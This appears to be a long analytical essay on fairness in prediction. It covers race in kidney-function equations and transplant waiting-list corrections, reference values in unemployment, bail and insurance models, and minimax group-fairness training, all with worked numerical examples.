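The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in 2020, and it spent ten months on the question. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the task force considered 26 approaches and took testimony from patients, clinicians and trainees. It judged each approach on whether laboratories could readily adopt it, how diverse the underlying data were, how well it matched measured GFR, and how it would affect patients' care. The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* reports that the task force narrowed the list to five and sought an approach that "balanced social justice with scientific rigor."

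The task force recommended the refit and wider use of a second blood test, cystatin C. The refit did well on the task force's criteria. It uses creatinine, which every laboratory already tests, and nearly a third of the people in the fitting data were Black. Its errors were acceptable for most clinical purposes and did not fall mainly on one group. Four of the researchers behind the refit, including Inker, sat on the task force.

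The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine made the opposite choice. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review on monitoring kidney disease in patients with diabetes, the federation supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of European populations. This substitution keeps the more accurate equation for most Europeans and leaves the full error with the Black minority. A policy that gives priority to the worst-off group would not treat the group's small size as a reason to accept larger errors for it.

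The refit also has a drawback for non-Black patients: it raises their estimates, which moves those just below 60 out of the range for kidney disease. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis. Shrestha, Haq and colleagues (2024), in *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, report predictions that more than 400,000 Black adults would be newly diagnosed and more than 500,000 would be moved to a more advanced stage. Williams argues for keeping race because the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR.

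That defense assumes that equal measured function should lead to equal treatment. Doctors also use the estimate to warn of kidney failure, and for that purpose the refit treats the groups more alike. AJMC's *Dual-Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment, New Data Find* describes a study of 62,000 adults by Gutiérrez and colleagues. Among people with an estimate of 60 under the old equation, Black participants developed kidney failure at 2.8 times the rate of others. Under the refit, the ratio was 1.3, and the data were compatible with no difference. The same estimate therefore indicates more similar risk in both groups, although it is further from measured GFR. The refit lowers Black patients' estimates compared with the old equation, so it should lead to earlier referrals, despite AJMC's warning that it could make these patients appear to be at lower risk and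 delay their care.

Doctors may not act on lower estimates. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) reports that the new equation moved Black patients into more severe stages of disease, but produced no meaningful change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists. Referrals depend on a doctor's judgment and a patient's access to care, so changing the estimate by a few points may have little effect on them.

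### A test that needs no race term

Cystatin C is a blood protein that the kidneys also filter. The equation based on it alone has never included race. Inker and colleagues found almost no bias in either group with this equation. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, notes that in Hsu and colleagues' work race did not affect how well such equations predicted GFR.

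Estimates from cystatin C alone were less precise than estimates that combined it with creatinine. The combined equation without race put more than 90 percent of estimates within 30 percent of measured GFR in both groups, and the gap between groups was smaller than with creatinine alone. Combining the markers is a better fix than either replacement for the creatinine equation. Both replacements redistribute an error that arises because creatinine levels differ between the two groups at the same GFR. Adding a second marker reduces that error, and nobody has to choose a reference value.

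Cystatin C also has weaknesses. Shrestha and colleagues point out that inflammation and high doses of steroids can distort its results. The test was also not yet widely used when the task force made its recommendation. Kaiser Permanente reports that the researchers expected it to become cheaper if more laboratories used it.

### Restoring time on the transplant list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, stopped transplant programs from using race-inclusive estimates on July 27, 2022. This helped future patients but did not restore the time lost by Black patients whose waiting time had started late. A second rule, effective January 5, 2023, gave every kidney program a year to inform its candidates, search its whole list for people the old equation had delayed, and ask the OPTN to correct their waiting time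 (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

Only candidates registered as Black or African American can qualify. The first rule removed race from the estimate, while the second uses race to identify the candidates the estimate had harmed. That is reasonable, since the multiplier never delayed anyone else, but it brings back the problem of classifying people by race. During the public consultation on later changes, commenters warned against excluding candidates of mixed background.

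A candidate also needs proof, which according to Obayemi and colleagues can be either an old laboratory report with an estimate above 20 for African American patients and below 20 for others, or a new race-neutral calculation below 20. The old report relies on the 2009 equation's non-Black value. The man of 50 could therefore recover waiting time with a report that shows 22 and 19, even though the refitted equation gives 20.4 for the same blood sample. For past tests, the network accepts the reference-value substitution that the task force did not choose for general use.

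Obayemi and colleagues studied how this worked at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant center in Illinois. They found that 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction.

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Had no qualifying laboratory record | 104 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a median of 1.7 years and a mean of 2.7. The gains ranged from one month to 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney.

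The 104 patients without records are harder to interpret. Some probably had the right blood test at a clinic whose files the center could not see. Others may never have been tested while their estimate was in the narrow range where the multiplier mattered, perhaps because they first learned of their disease when they needed emergency dialysis. The equation did not delay this second group, but poor access to care may well have. A correction that depends on old test results most helps people who saw doctors regularly. Schold, a transplant researcher whose work Glasgow (2026) describes in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, raises the same concern. The Northwestern data do not show this pattern by neighborhood, since patients who gained time and those who did not came from similarly deprived areas. However, the researchers knew only each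 patient's zip code, a rough guide to personal circumstances.

The median gain was the same nationally. Khazanchi and colleagues, whose study appears in HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), found that 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years by June 2025, for a total of 51,061 years. Schold found that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, and that the share varied between centers. Some centers may have had more patients who qualified or been better at finding old records.

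The OPTN has since tightened the procedure. Since September 10, 2025, programs must have written protocols that list which sources they will search for old results, and they must tell candidates whether they found any evidence (OPTN policy notice, 2025).

### Who gains when kidneys are scarce

Khazanchi and colleagues estimate that the policy raised transplants among Black candidates by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. Rates then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 listings a month, the same pace as for other candidates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that the increase occurred both in Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and in those who joined after.

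The study found no significant change for everyone else, but other candidates may still have received fewer transplants than they would have without the policy. Black candidates made up 31.1 percent of the sample, so if the supply of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others. But the supply grew. *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025) reports a record 28,142 kidney transplants in 2023, mainly because of more kidneys from deceased donors, and growth of this kind can hide a loss of that size. A correction should also displace some candidates, because the old equation had moved them ahead of Black candidates who were equally ill by the same blood test.

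Scarcity also affects the choice between the two replacements. Under the substitution, a man of 50 can start accruing time when his creatinine reaches 3.4, and under the refit when it reaches 3.6. The substitution starts everyone's time earlier, but because each equation applies to all candidates, people of the same age and sex stay in the same order under either one. Black patients moved up the list because the multiplier was removed. The choice of replacement mainly affects how candidates rank against patients whose waiting time starts with dialysis instead of an estimate, and against patients of different ages.

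### When a low estimate helps and when it harms

Tang and colleagues' rule looks for the reference value that gives the least advantaged people the best predictions. For kidney function, it is unclear which direction is best. The transplant list favors a low estimate. A class of drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors, which protect the kidneys and the heart, favors a high one. Shrestha and colleagues state that doctors can start these drugs at an estimate of 20 or above, and can continue them if it later falls below 20. The two rules meet at almost the same number. For the man of 50, they give these results:

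| | 2009 equation | Substitution | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Can start accruing waiting time | no | yes | no |
| Can start an SGLT2 inhibitor | yes | no | yes |

The best reference value would be "non-Black" for getting him onto the list, but "Black" for getting him the drug. A low estimate can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove, or lead a hospital to turn down someone who wants to donate a kidney to a relative. The value that most benefits Black patients therefore depends on the decision being made.

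Tang and colleagues' method allows different reference values on different links, so a hospital could in principle use one estimate for the transplant list and another for drugs. But the man's true GFR is the same for both. If the estimate is too low, he may get too little of a drug, and if it is too high, a normal dose may build up in his blood, and a hospital may accept a donor who cannot safely spare a kidney. In these decisions, a more favorable number helps him only if it is also more accurate. GFR is an independent standard in Rawls's sense, like a defendant's guilt, and an estimate that departs from it to help someone can injure that person.

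Using one estimate for every purpose is becoming more common. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of American pharmacy organizations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions. These would replace the Cockcroft–Gault formula, an older formula based on weight, age, sex and creatinine but not race. The change would make dosing consistent with the rest of kidney care, but it would also introduce the refitted equation's errors into drug doses, including its underestimate of kidney function in Black patients. The case for adding cystatin C is therefore strongest when a dose depends on the result.

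The transplant list is different because its cutoff of 20 is a rule for sharing out kidneys. The OPTN can change the cutoff, or credit candidates with extra waiting time as it did in 2023, without changing anyone's estimate. Patients can then move up the list while their doctors choose drugs using the most accurate estimate available.

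## Scoring everyone as the average person: unemployment profiling, bail and insurance

Refitting the kidney equation without race changed the weight of age, because the two were correlated in the data. A benefits office, court or insurer has the same problem when it removes a protected trait from its model but keeps facts correlated with it. The weights on those facts then absorb part of the trait's effect, which economists call omitted-variable bias. Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) proposes preventing this by including the trait when fitting the model, then entering the trait's population average for everyone when scoring. That average is a reference value, but nobody chooses it to benefit a particular group.

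### How a zip code absorbs a missing trait

Suppose a benefits office predicts the risk that a jobseeker will still be out of work when unemployment benefits run out:

risk = 0.10 + 0.06·group + 0.04·zip

Here "group" is 1 for members of a protected group and "zip" is 1 for people who live in a flagged zip code. Half of all jobseekers live in the flagged zip code. Group members make up 75 percent of jobseekers there and 25 percent of those elsewhere, a difference of 50 percentage points.

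If the office leaves out group and refits the model, the coefficient on the zip code becomes

0.04 + 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.07.

The extra 0.03 comes from the higher share of group members in the zip code, not from living there, and the model now adds it to every resident's score, whether or not they belong to the group. Under Pope and Sydnor's method, the office keeps group in the model, so the coefficient on the zip code stays at 0.04, and enters 0.50 as the group value for everyone.

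| | Elsewhere | Flagged zip code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average risk | 0.115 | 0.185 | 0.07 |
| Group left out | 0.115 | 0.185 | 0.07 |
| Everyone given the average | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Group and zip code both left out | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The difference can affect who gets help. Suppose that having worked in a declining industry adds 0.05 to the risk and is unrelated to the other two facts. One claimant lives in the flagged zip code, another comes from a declining industry, and the office has one place left in a program for people at high risk. If the office leaves out group, the first claimant gets the place, because the zip code adds 0.07 to the score and the industry adds only 0.05. If the office uses the average instead, the second claimant gets it.

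Averaging makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. They are off by 0.015 on average in each area, while the model that omits group gets both area averages right. But banning the zip code as well would make the predictions off by 0.035. This fits Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method removes proxy effects and predicts better than a ban on every contentious variable.

The method removes only the influence of group membership that the zip code would otherwise have picked up. Group members still get higher scores on average, 0.16 against 0.14, because more of them live in the flagged zip code. A critic who blames housing discrimination for where people live would object to that difference too, and averaging does not remove it.

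It also requires a fitted model that separates the effects of the two variables. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a related test, in which an auditor adds the protected trait to a model and checks whether the model relies less on the suspected proxy. The test can fail when two variables predict the outcome equally well. Lasso regression, a common technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, may then drop either one. If it dropped group and kept the zip code, entering the average for group would change nothing.

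### Claimants who must accept help

Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which the United States established in 1993. States use it to predict how long unemployment claimants will be out of work, or how likely they are to use up their benefits. Claimants with high predictions must take part in employment and training services early on or lose their benefits.

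State rules already restrict what such a model may contain. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process* requires the state to calculate each claimant's probability from coefficients on "nondiscriminatory variables", including industry or occupation. A model that leaves out race and sex satisfies the wording of this rule, but if men and women work in different industries, its coefficients on industry can absorb part of the effect of sex. Pope and Sydnor's method would remove that part, although the state would have to include sex when fitting the model.

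A high score can help or hurt the claimant. Someone who wants training gains from it, while someone who only wants the benefits gets an additional obligation. The title of Black, Smith and colleagues' (2002) study of the Kentucky system, *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, reflects both possibilities. Choosing the reference value that most benefits a disadvantaged group would first require deciding which of these effects matters more, whereas using the average does not.

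If the number of places is fixed, the choice of reference value doesn't affect who gets one, because the risk formula here is additive and any reference value leaves the claimants in the same order. Keeping group in the model during fitting does change the order, because it holds the zip code's coefficient at 0.04.

### Criminal records and missed hearings

In bail decisions, a high score is clearly bad for the defendant. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed eight widely used tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole. All eight leave out race, and all use criminal history or past crime in an area. They differ on whether to use education and employment. A federal parole score dropped both, because its designers considered them "heavily correlated with race", but it kept prior convictions, which are probably also correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie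 doubt that a tool could leave out everything correlated with race, because there might be nothing left to predict with.

They explain the alternatives with an invented population of 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Of the Black defendants, 80 percent have a criminal record and 80 percent would miss a hearing. For white defendants, the figures are 30 and 20 percent. With race in the model, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing a hearing. Without race, it adds 70.7, because 16.6 points of the effect of race are now counted as an effect of the record.

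Yang and Dobbie recommend two replacements. The first is Pope and Sydnor's method, which enters everyone's race as 50 percent Black. The second, which Yang and Dobbie call "minorities-as-whites", fits the model to white defendants only and then applies it to all defendants. The table shows predicted risks in percent, calculated from their example.

| Model | No record | Record | Gap between Black and white averages | Average for all |
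|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race used | 4 if white, 37 if Black | 58 if white, 91 if Black | 60 | 50 |
| Race left out | 11 | 82 | 35 | 50 |
| Everyone given the average | 20 | 74 | 27 | 50 |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 0 | 67 | 33 | 37 |

Averaging gives the smallest gap, which comes entirely from the different shares of people with records. The model fitted to white defendants gives the lowest scores, with an average of 53 percent for Black defendants, compared with 64 under averaging. But it predicts 37 missed hearings when 50 would occur. A court that detains anyone above 70 percent would detain all 55 people with records under averaging and nobody under the white-only model. If the court instead had 55 cells and filled them starting with the highest-risk people, it would detain the same 55 people under either model.

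Yang and Dobbie also tested both replacements on New York City pretrial data. They found that nearly all the commonly used algorithms had substantial proxy effects that worked against Black defendants, and that either replacement would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained.

Neither replacement corrects for a misleading criminal record. If police arrest Black people for conduct they overlook in white people, a record is weaker evidence about a Black defendant, but averaging adds the same 54.1 points for anyone with a record. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this problem and know of no systematic remedy. They give it as a reason to fit the model to white defendants, whose records may reflect their conduct more accurately. That could improve the estimate of what a record means, but a Black defendant with an unjustified record would still get the full penalty for it.

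Bail data have another gap because courts learn whether a defendant shows up only if the judge released that defendant. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City. They define algorithmic discrimination differently, as a systematic difference in the inputs of people who would behave the same way if released. Removing such differences also made the predictions more accurate. Removing racial influence therefore does not always reduce accuracy, at least when the original data are a biased sample.

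### Using race to remove its influence

The Equal Protection Clause of the U.S. Constitution restricts how governments may classify people by race, and tool designers have generally left race out of their models because of this. Yang and Dobbie argue that this defeats the purpose of the rule. A model without race still scores people partly by race, through records and zip codes. To measure how much of a record's predictive power is due to race, the designer has to include race when estimating the model. The finished tool then gives the same score to any two defendants who differ only in race.

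They add that courts do not treat every official use of race as suspect. For example, the government asks about race in the census, and police use it in descriptions of suspects. *Race-Aware Algorithms* makes a similar distinction and argues that courts should look at when and how designers use race. It also points out that a prediction problem usually has several good solutions, so a person who does worse under a revised model was not necessarily entitled to the old one.

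Prince and Schwarcz, in an article on proxy discrimination in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest that the law could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables. But they also say that this "explicitly discriminates" in order to prevent discrimination, a claim Yang and Dobbie quote and reject. Both sides are partly right. Race affects the coefficients, and some people get a worse score as a result, but no one's score depends on their own race. The second fact seems more important to a defendant, since the complaint against racial classification is mainly that it judges individuals by their group.

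In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and it remains unclear how the justices would view a tool that uses race only in estimation. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its civil rights regulations to carry out an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability, under which practices are judged by their results. Banks et al. (2026) argue for the opposite course, because AI will often reproduce racial disparities even if nobody intends it. If courts stop looking at results, a model that merely omits race becomes easier to defend, although it may still penalize people for living near members of a certain group.

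### What a single identity does to incentives

So far this section has assumed that the groups' risks are fixed, but people also respond to how decision-makers treat them. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu 2025) starts from a model by the economists Coate and Loury, in which an employer's low expectations of a group can be self-fulfilling.

Suppose an employer sees only a test result and each applicant's group. The numbers are invented.

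| | High result | Middle result | Low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Unqualified applicants | 10% | 20% | 70% |

At first, 60 percent of group W and 30 percent of group B are qualified. The employer hires anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. An applicant with a middle result has a 69 percent chance of being qualified if they are from W and a 39 percent chance if they are from B, so the employer hires applicants with middle results from W and rejects those from B.

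Anyone can become qualified by paying for training. Training raises the chance of being hired from 30 to 90 percent in group W, a gain of 60 points, and from 10 to 60 percent in group B, a gain of 50. Suppose that 60 percent of people in either group find training worth the cost for a gain of 60 points, but only 30 percent do for a gain of 50. Then 60 percent of W and 30 percent of B get trained, which confirms the employer's expectations even though the groups don't differ in ability or in what training costs them.

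A rule requiring equal hiring rates may not break this cycle. The employer hires 66 percent of W. To reach the same rate in B, it could accept everyone with a high or middle result and about a third of those with a low one. Training would then raise a B applicant's chance of being hired by only 39 percentage points, because unqualified applicants would often be hired too. Coate and Loury showed that such patronizing standards can persist.

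Zhu's rule, called common identity, makes the employer use one score for everyone with the same test result:

score(x) = w₁·f(W, x) + w₂·f(B, x)

Here f is the model's probability that a person in that group with result x is qualified, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. With equal weights, everyone with a middle result gets (69 + 39)/2 = 54 percent. The employer may choose any single cutoff. Training therefore helps both groups equally, and both end up equally qualified.

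The weights have to be the same for every x. If they varied with each group's share of the people with a given feature, the result would be the same as a model fitted without group data. In the earlier example, the office left out group, which in effect weighted group membership at 75 percent in the flagged zip code and 25 percent elsewhere. This difference in weights brought group back into the score. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu (2024) argues that no rule can reliably undo this if the employer has only color-blind data.

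Giving both groups the same incentive to train doesn't guarantee that the incentive is strong. If W and B are the same size, 55 percent of all applicants with middle results are qualified, so the employer hires them and 60 percent of each group go on to train. If B makes up 80 percent of applicants, only 46 percent of those with middle results are qualified, so the employer rejects them all. Both groups then settle at 30 percent qualified, which leaves B no better off and W worse off. The rule also requires a regulator to be able to inspect the beliefs behind the decision, which is possible when a model produces them but not when an interviewer does.

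### When the reference value is a price

Insurers charge people according to predicted cost, so the choice of reference value directly affects what people pay. A 2004 European Union directive required equal premiums for men and women but let member states exempt insurers with statistics showing that sex mattered to the risk. In the *Test-Achats* case of March 2011, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption because it had no time limit and so could postpone equal treatment indefinitely. Insurers had to charge unisex premiums on new contracts from December 21, 2012.

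The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allowed insurers to price by other genuine risk factors, such as the size of a car's engine, even if more men drive powerful cars. This leaves room for proxy effects. Suppose an insurer has 100 female and 100 male customers with these expected yearly claims, in euros:

| | Small engine | Large engine |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 (80 drivers) | 500 (20 drivers) |
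| Men | 400 (40 drivers) | 900 (60 drivers) |

If the insurer ignores sex and charges the average cost for each engine size, the premium is €333 for a small engine and €800 for a large one. A woman with a large engine pays €300 more than her expected claims because three quarters of the drivers of such cars are men.

Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, instead propose calculating a price for each sex and averaging the two, with the same weights for every kind of customer. With equal weights, the prices are €350 and €700. The formula is the same as Zhu's, with costs in place of probabilities. As with Yang and Dobbie's method, the insurer needs to know customers' sex to estimate costs but not to set an individual's price.

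These prices bring in €98,000, but claims come to €104,000. The shortfall arises because engine size affects claims more for men, and men own most of the large engines. If sex added the same amount at both engine sizes, equal weights would cover the costs exactly. To break even, the insurer could raise both prices by about 6 percent, to €371 and €743, or give men a weight of 64 percent instead of 50, which leads to €364 and €755. The choice mainly affects how much owners of large engines pay.

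Scoring everyone as a woman would give the lowest prices, €300 and €500, but it would bring in only €76,000.

### Who pays for a favorable value

Giving everyone the most beneficial reference value can leave an insurer unable to cover its costs. Suppose a health insurer expects to pay €600 a year for each of 1,000 women and €400 for each of 1,000 men, a total of €1 million. If it charges everyone €500, it covers its costs. If it treats women as the least advantaged group and gives everyone the most beneficial reference value, "man", it charges everyone €400 and loses €200,000 a year, which it can't sustain without other income.

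The €500 average premium may not last if customers can leave, because men pay €100 more than their expected claims. If half of the men cancel, the remaining 1,500 customers' expected claims total €800,000, and the premium has to rise to €533. If all the men leave, women pay €600 again and the men have no insurance. Compulsory insurance prevents this.

This method has a similar limit in bail decisions. Scoring every defendant as white lowers predicted risk, so with a fixed cutoff more people are released before trial, but some of them will miss hearings despite their lower scores.

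In an additive model, giving everyone the average value of the protected trait removes the differences due to that trait without changing the total prediction, so the decision-maker can usually accept it. It also avoids making one group the standard for everyone else. It requires data on the trait and a choice of population, since the share of women among all adults may differ from their share among an insurer's customers. Where the trait interacts with other facts, it is safer to calculate a prediction for each group and average the results, as Zhu and Lindholm and colleagues do, than to enter the trait's average value into the model.

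But the average gives no priority to people who are badly off. When the health insurer replaces separate premiums with a single premium of €500, a poor man pays €100 more and a rich woman €100 less. Choosing the most beneficial value at least makes clear whom the policy is meant to help. That choice requires identifying the least advantaged group, knowing whether a high score helps or harms its members, and finding money to cover the difference. Tang and colleagues' search for reference values doesn't account for that money. Adding a budget would rule out "man" as the health insurer's reference value and make €500 the lowest single premium it could charge.

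A government could subsidize a lower premium. With a subsidy of €100,000, the insurer could charge everyone €450, which amounts to scoring everyone as 25 percent female. With €200,000, it could charge €400, but half of the subsidy would go to men. If the aim is to help women with low incomes, paying part of their premiums directly would achieve more for the same money.

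## Training a model for its worst-off group

Reference values and refitting change how a model uses facts such as sex, race or marital status. Other researchers have instead used Rawls's maximin idea to judge a model's results. They measure how often the model is wrong about each group and try to make the highest error rate as low as possible.

The usual name for this aim is minimax group fairness. Of all the models a lender could train, it selects the one whose largest group error is smallest. Suppose one model is wrong about 5 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and another is wrong about 10 and 20 percent. The second is the minimax choice, because its largest error is 20 percent instead of 30. (The term reverses "maximin" because errors are bad. Minimizing the largest error rate is the same as maximizing the lowest accuracy.)

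*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposed the criterion for models that sort people into classes. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) then developed a training procedure and proved that it approaches the minimax choice.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over everyone, so a small group has little influence on the result. Diana and colleagues repeat ordinary training many times with different weights. They describe this as a game between a learner, which chooses the model, and a regulator, which sets the weights:

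1. Each group's weight starts at its share of the population.
2. The learner chooses the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × error), where "error" is that group's error rate under the chosen model and η is a step size.
4. The game returns to step 2 with the new weights.

Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of applicants and group B 20 percent, and the lender has three possible models.

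| | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 20% |
| Model 3 | 20% | 20% |

In the first round, model 1 has a weighted error of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent, the lowest of the three, so the learner chooses it. With a step size of 4 (large, to show the change quickly), A's weight grows from 0.80 to 0.80 × e^(4 × 0.05) = 0.98, and B's grows from 0.20 to 0.20 × e^(4 × 0.30) = 0.66. B's weight has more than tripled, which raises its share of the total from 20 percent to about 40 percent.

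| | Weight shares, A and B | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80 and 20 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | Model 1 |
| Round 2 | 60 and 40 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 20.0 | Model 2 |

After the second round, the weights are 1.46 and 1.48, so a fifth of the applicants have about half of the total weight. The learner chooses model 2 whenever B has more than a third of the weight, so it chooses model 2 in every later round.

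The finished model is a lottery that gives the model from each round an equal chance of being picked. After two rounds, its average error would be 7.5 percent for A and 25 percent for B. After 100 rounds, with model 2 chosen in 99 of them, the averages would be 9.95 and 20.1 percent. A lottery can do better for the worst-off group than any single model. If the lender also had a model with errors of 25 percent for A and 15 percent for B, a coin toss between that model and model 2 would give both groups an average error of 17.5 percent.

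The proof guarantees a result within one percentage point of the best possible after about 3,500 rounds for two groups and about 11,500 for ten. It assumes the learner finds the best model in every round. That is feasible for linear regression but usually not for yes-or-no decisions, for which Diana and colleagues call their method a "principled heuristic."

The regulator raises a group's weight because the model is often wrong about it, so nobody has to decide that the group deserves priority. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes the weight a planner gives to a group's errors, which is a value choice, from the amount of data on the group. The distinction matters because a group's measured error rate can be high by chance when there is little data on it. If the records cover only 40 members of B, an error rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 6 percentage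 points.

### Equal errors and unnecessary harm

Someone who wants equal error rates would choose model 3 over model 2, even though model 3 makes 100 more mistakes per 1,000 members of A and no fewer mistakes about B. A lender could turn model 2 into model 3 by deliberately deciding some of A's cases wrongly.

Minimax alone does not rule out model 3, because its largest error is 20 percent, the same as model 2's. Martinez and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, "no unnecessary harm," which a model fails if another available model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Model 3 fails because model 2 is better for A and equally good for B. The game would never produce model 3 either, because it always gives A some weight.

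With two groups, the minimax model also has the smallest gap among the models that do no unnecessary harm. With three groups, a different model can have the smallest gap. Suppose one model has errors of 10, 18 and 20 percent for the three groups, and another has 16, 16 and 22. Each has a lower error for at least one group, so neither does unnecessary harm. The second has the smaller gap, 6 points instead of 10, but the first is the minimax model because its largest error is 20 percent rather than 22.

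Diana and colleagues compared minimax with equal errors on the COMPAS data, using groups defined by race and by sex. On the data used for training, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 29.5 to 32.5 percent, while the model trained for equal errors was wrong about 38 to 39 percent of the time for every group. Every group therefore did worse under equal errors, including the worst-served one. Martinez and colleagues prove that errors can be equalized at the minimax model's largest group error, which would be about 32.5 percent here, by adding mistakes for the better-served groups. The equal-error algorithm did not find such a solution, perhaps because the groups overlapped and the algorithm was limited to a simple linear rule.

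### The objection to leveling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "leveling down" for changes like the one from model 2 to model 3, which make a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Its example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reclassify Black patients whose predictions are uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

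Suppose the hospital does this until it can accept no more false alarms, and the system then detects 70 percent of future cancers among Black patients and 80 percent among white patients. The hospital could still equalize the rates by reclassifying uncertain white patients as low risk. For every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the system would miss 100 more, and no Black patient would benefit.

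Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this happens because requiring equality between groups doesn't specify the level at which they should be equal. Software that meets the requirement as accurately as possible changes the least certain decisions in both groups, since those changes reduce accuracy the least. Reports that give only the gap between groups therefore don't show who was made worse off.

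They accept leveling down in some circumstances. A university may have to end privileges for men to open scarce places to women. In Benton County, Oregon, officials temporarily stopped issuing any marriage licenses in support of same-sex couples. But they think such reasons for leveling down rarely apply to a prediction system, and especially not to cancer screening, where detecting a white patient's cancer takes nothing away from a Black patient.

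Minimax with the second requirement avoids the objection because a rise in A's errors can count as an improvement only if another group gains. But it still allows a large loss for a tiny gain. If a fourth model had errors of 19.9 percent for both groups, minimax would prefer it to model 2, although A's error would rise by 9.9 points and B's would fall by only 0.1. This resembles the objection about a billion dollars and a penny that Rawls raised against his own principle. As a compromise, Diana and colleagues propose setting a ceiling on every group's error and then minimizing the overall error. With a ceiling of 20 percent, the lender would keep model 2 and its overall error of 12 percent.

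Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar remedy. They would set a minimum rate, such as the share of cancers detected, for every group and leave the level to public discussion. On the Adult data, they raised women's rate of favorable predictions to match men's without lowering the men's rate, though accuracy fell somewhat. They acknowledge, however, that someone has to supply the additional loans or follow-up scans that more favorable predictions require.

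When the supply of a resource is fixed, minimax and equality can lead to the same allocation. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) considers a rule that gives the worse-served of two groups as much benefit as possible. Except in degenerate cases, this rule gives both groups equal expected benefits, because as long as one group has less, moving some of the resource to it raises the minimum.

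A minimum or a ceiling is also needed when only one kind of error matters. A court could reduce false positives to zero for every group by never flagging anyone. On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues found that limiting every group's false positive rate to 5 percent gave an overall error of 39 percent, and limiting it to zero gave 44 percent. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) tracks both kinds of error in medical images. In each small batch of training images, it finds the subgroup of sick patients with the lowest average predicted risk and the subgroup of healthy patients with the highest. It then penalizes mistakes in ranking these patients. The worst-served subgroup can therefore be different for sick and healthy patients.

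### Groups that nobody has labeled

These methods require group labels during training, which speech recognizers and similar services often lack. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) protect unlabeled groups by focusing training on the examples the model handles worst.

Hashimoto and colleagues' method sets a threshold, ignores every example whose loss (a numerical measure of error) is below it, and squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 contributes 0, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.2² = 0.04, and a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.4² = 0.16. If a group has high losses, its members dominate the total even though nobody has identified them. They prove that the method limits the average loss of every group above a chosen minimum size, though the limit becomes looser as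 that minimum gets smaller.

They were also concerned that badly served users would leave, so the next model would have less data about people like them and serve them even worse. In a simulation that began with two equally large and equally well-served groups, ordinary training had driven out nearly all of one group after 500 rounds. Their method kept the minority's accuracy at about 80 percent.

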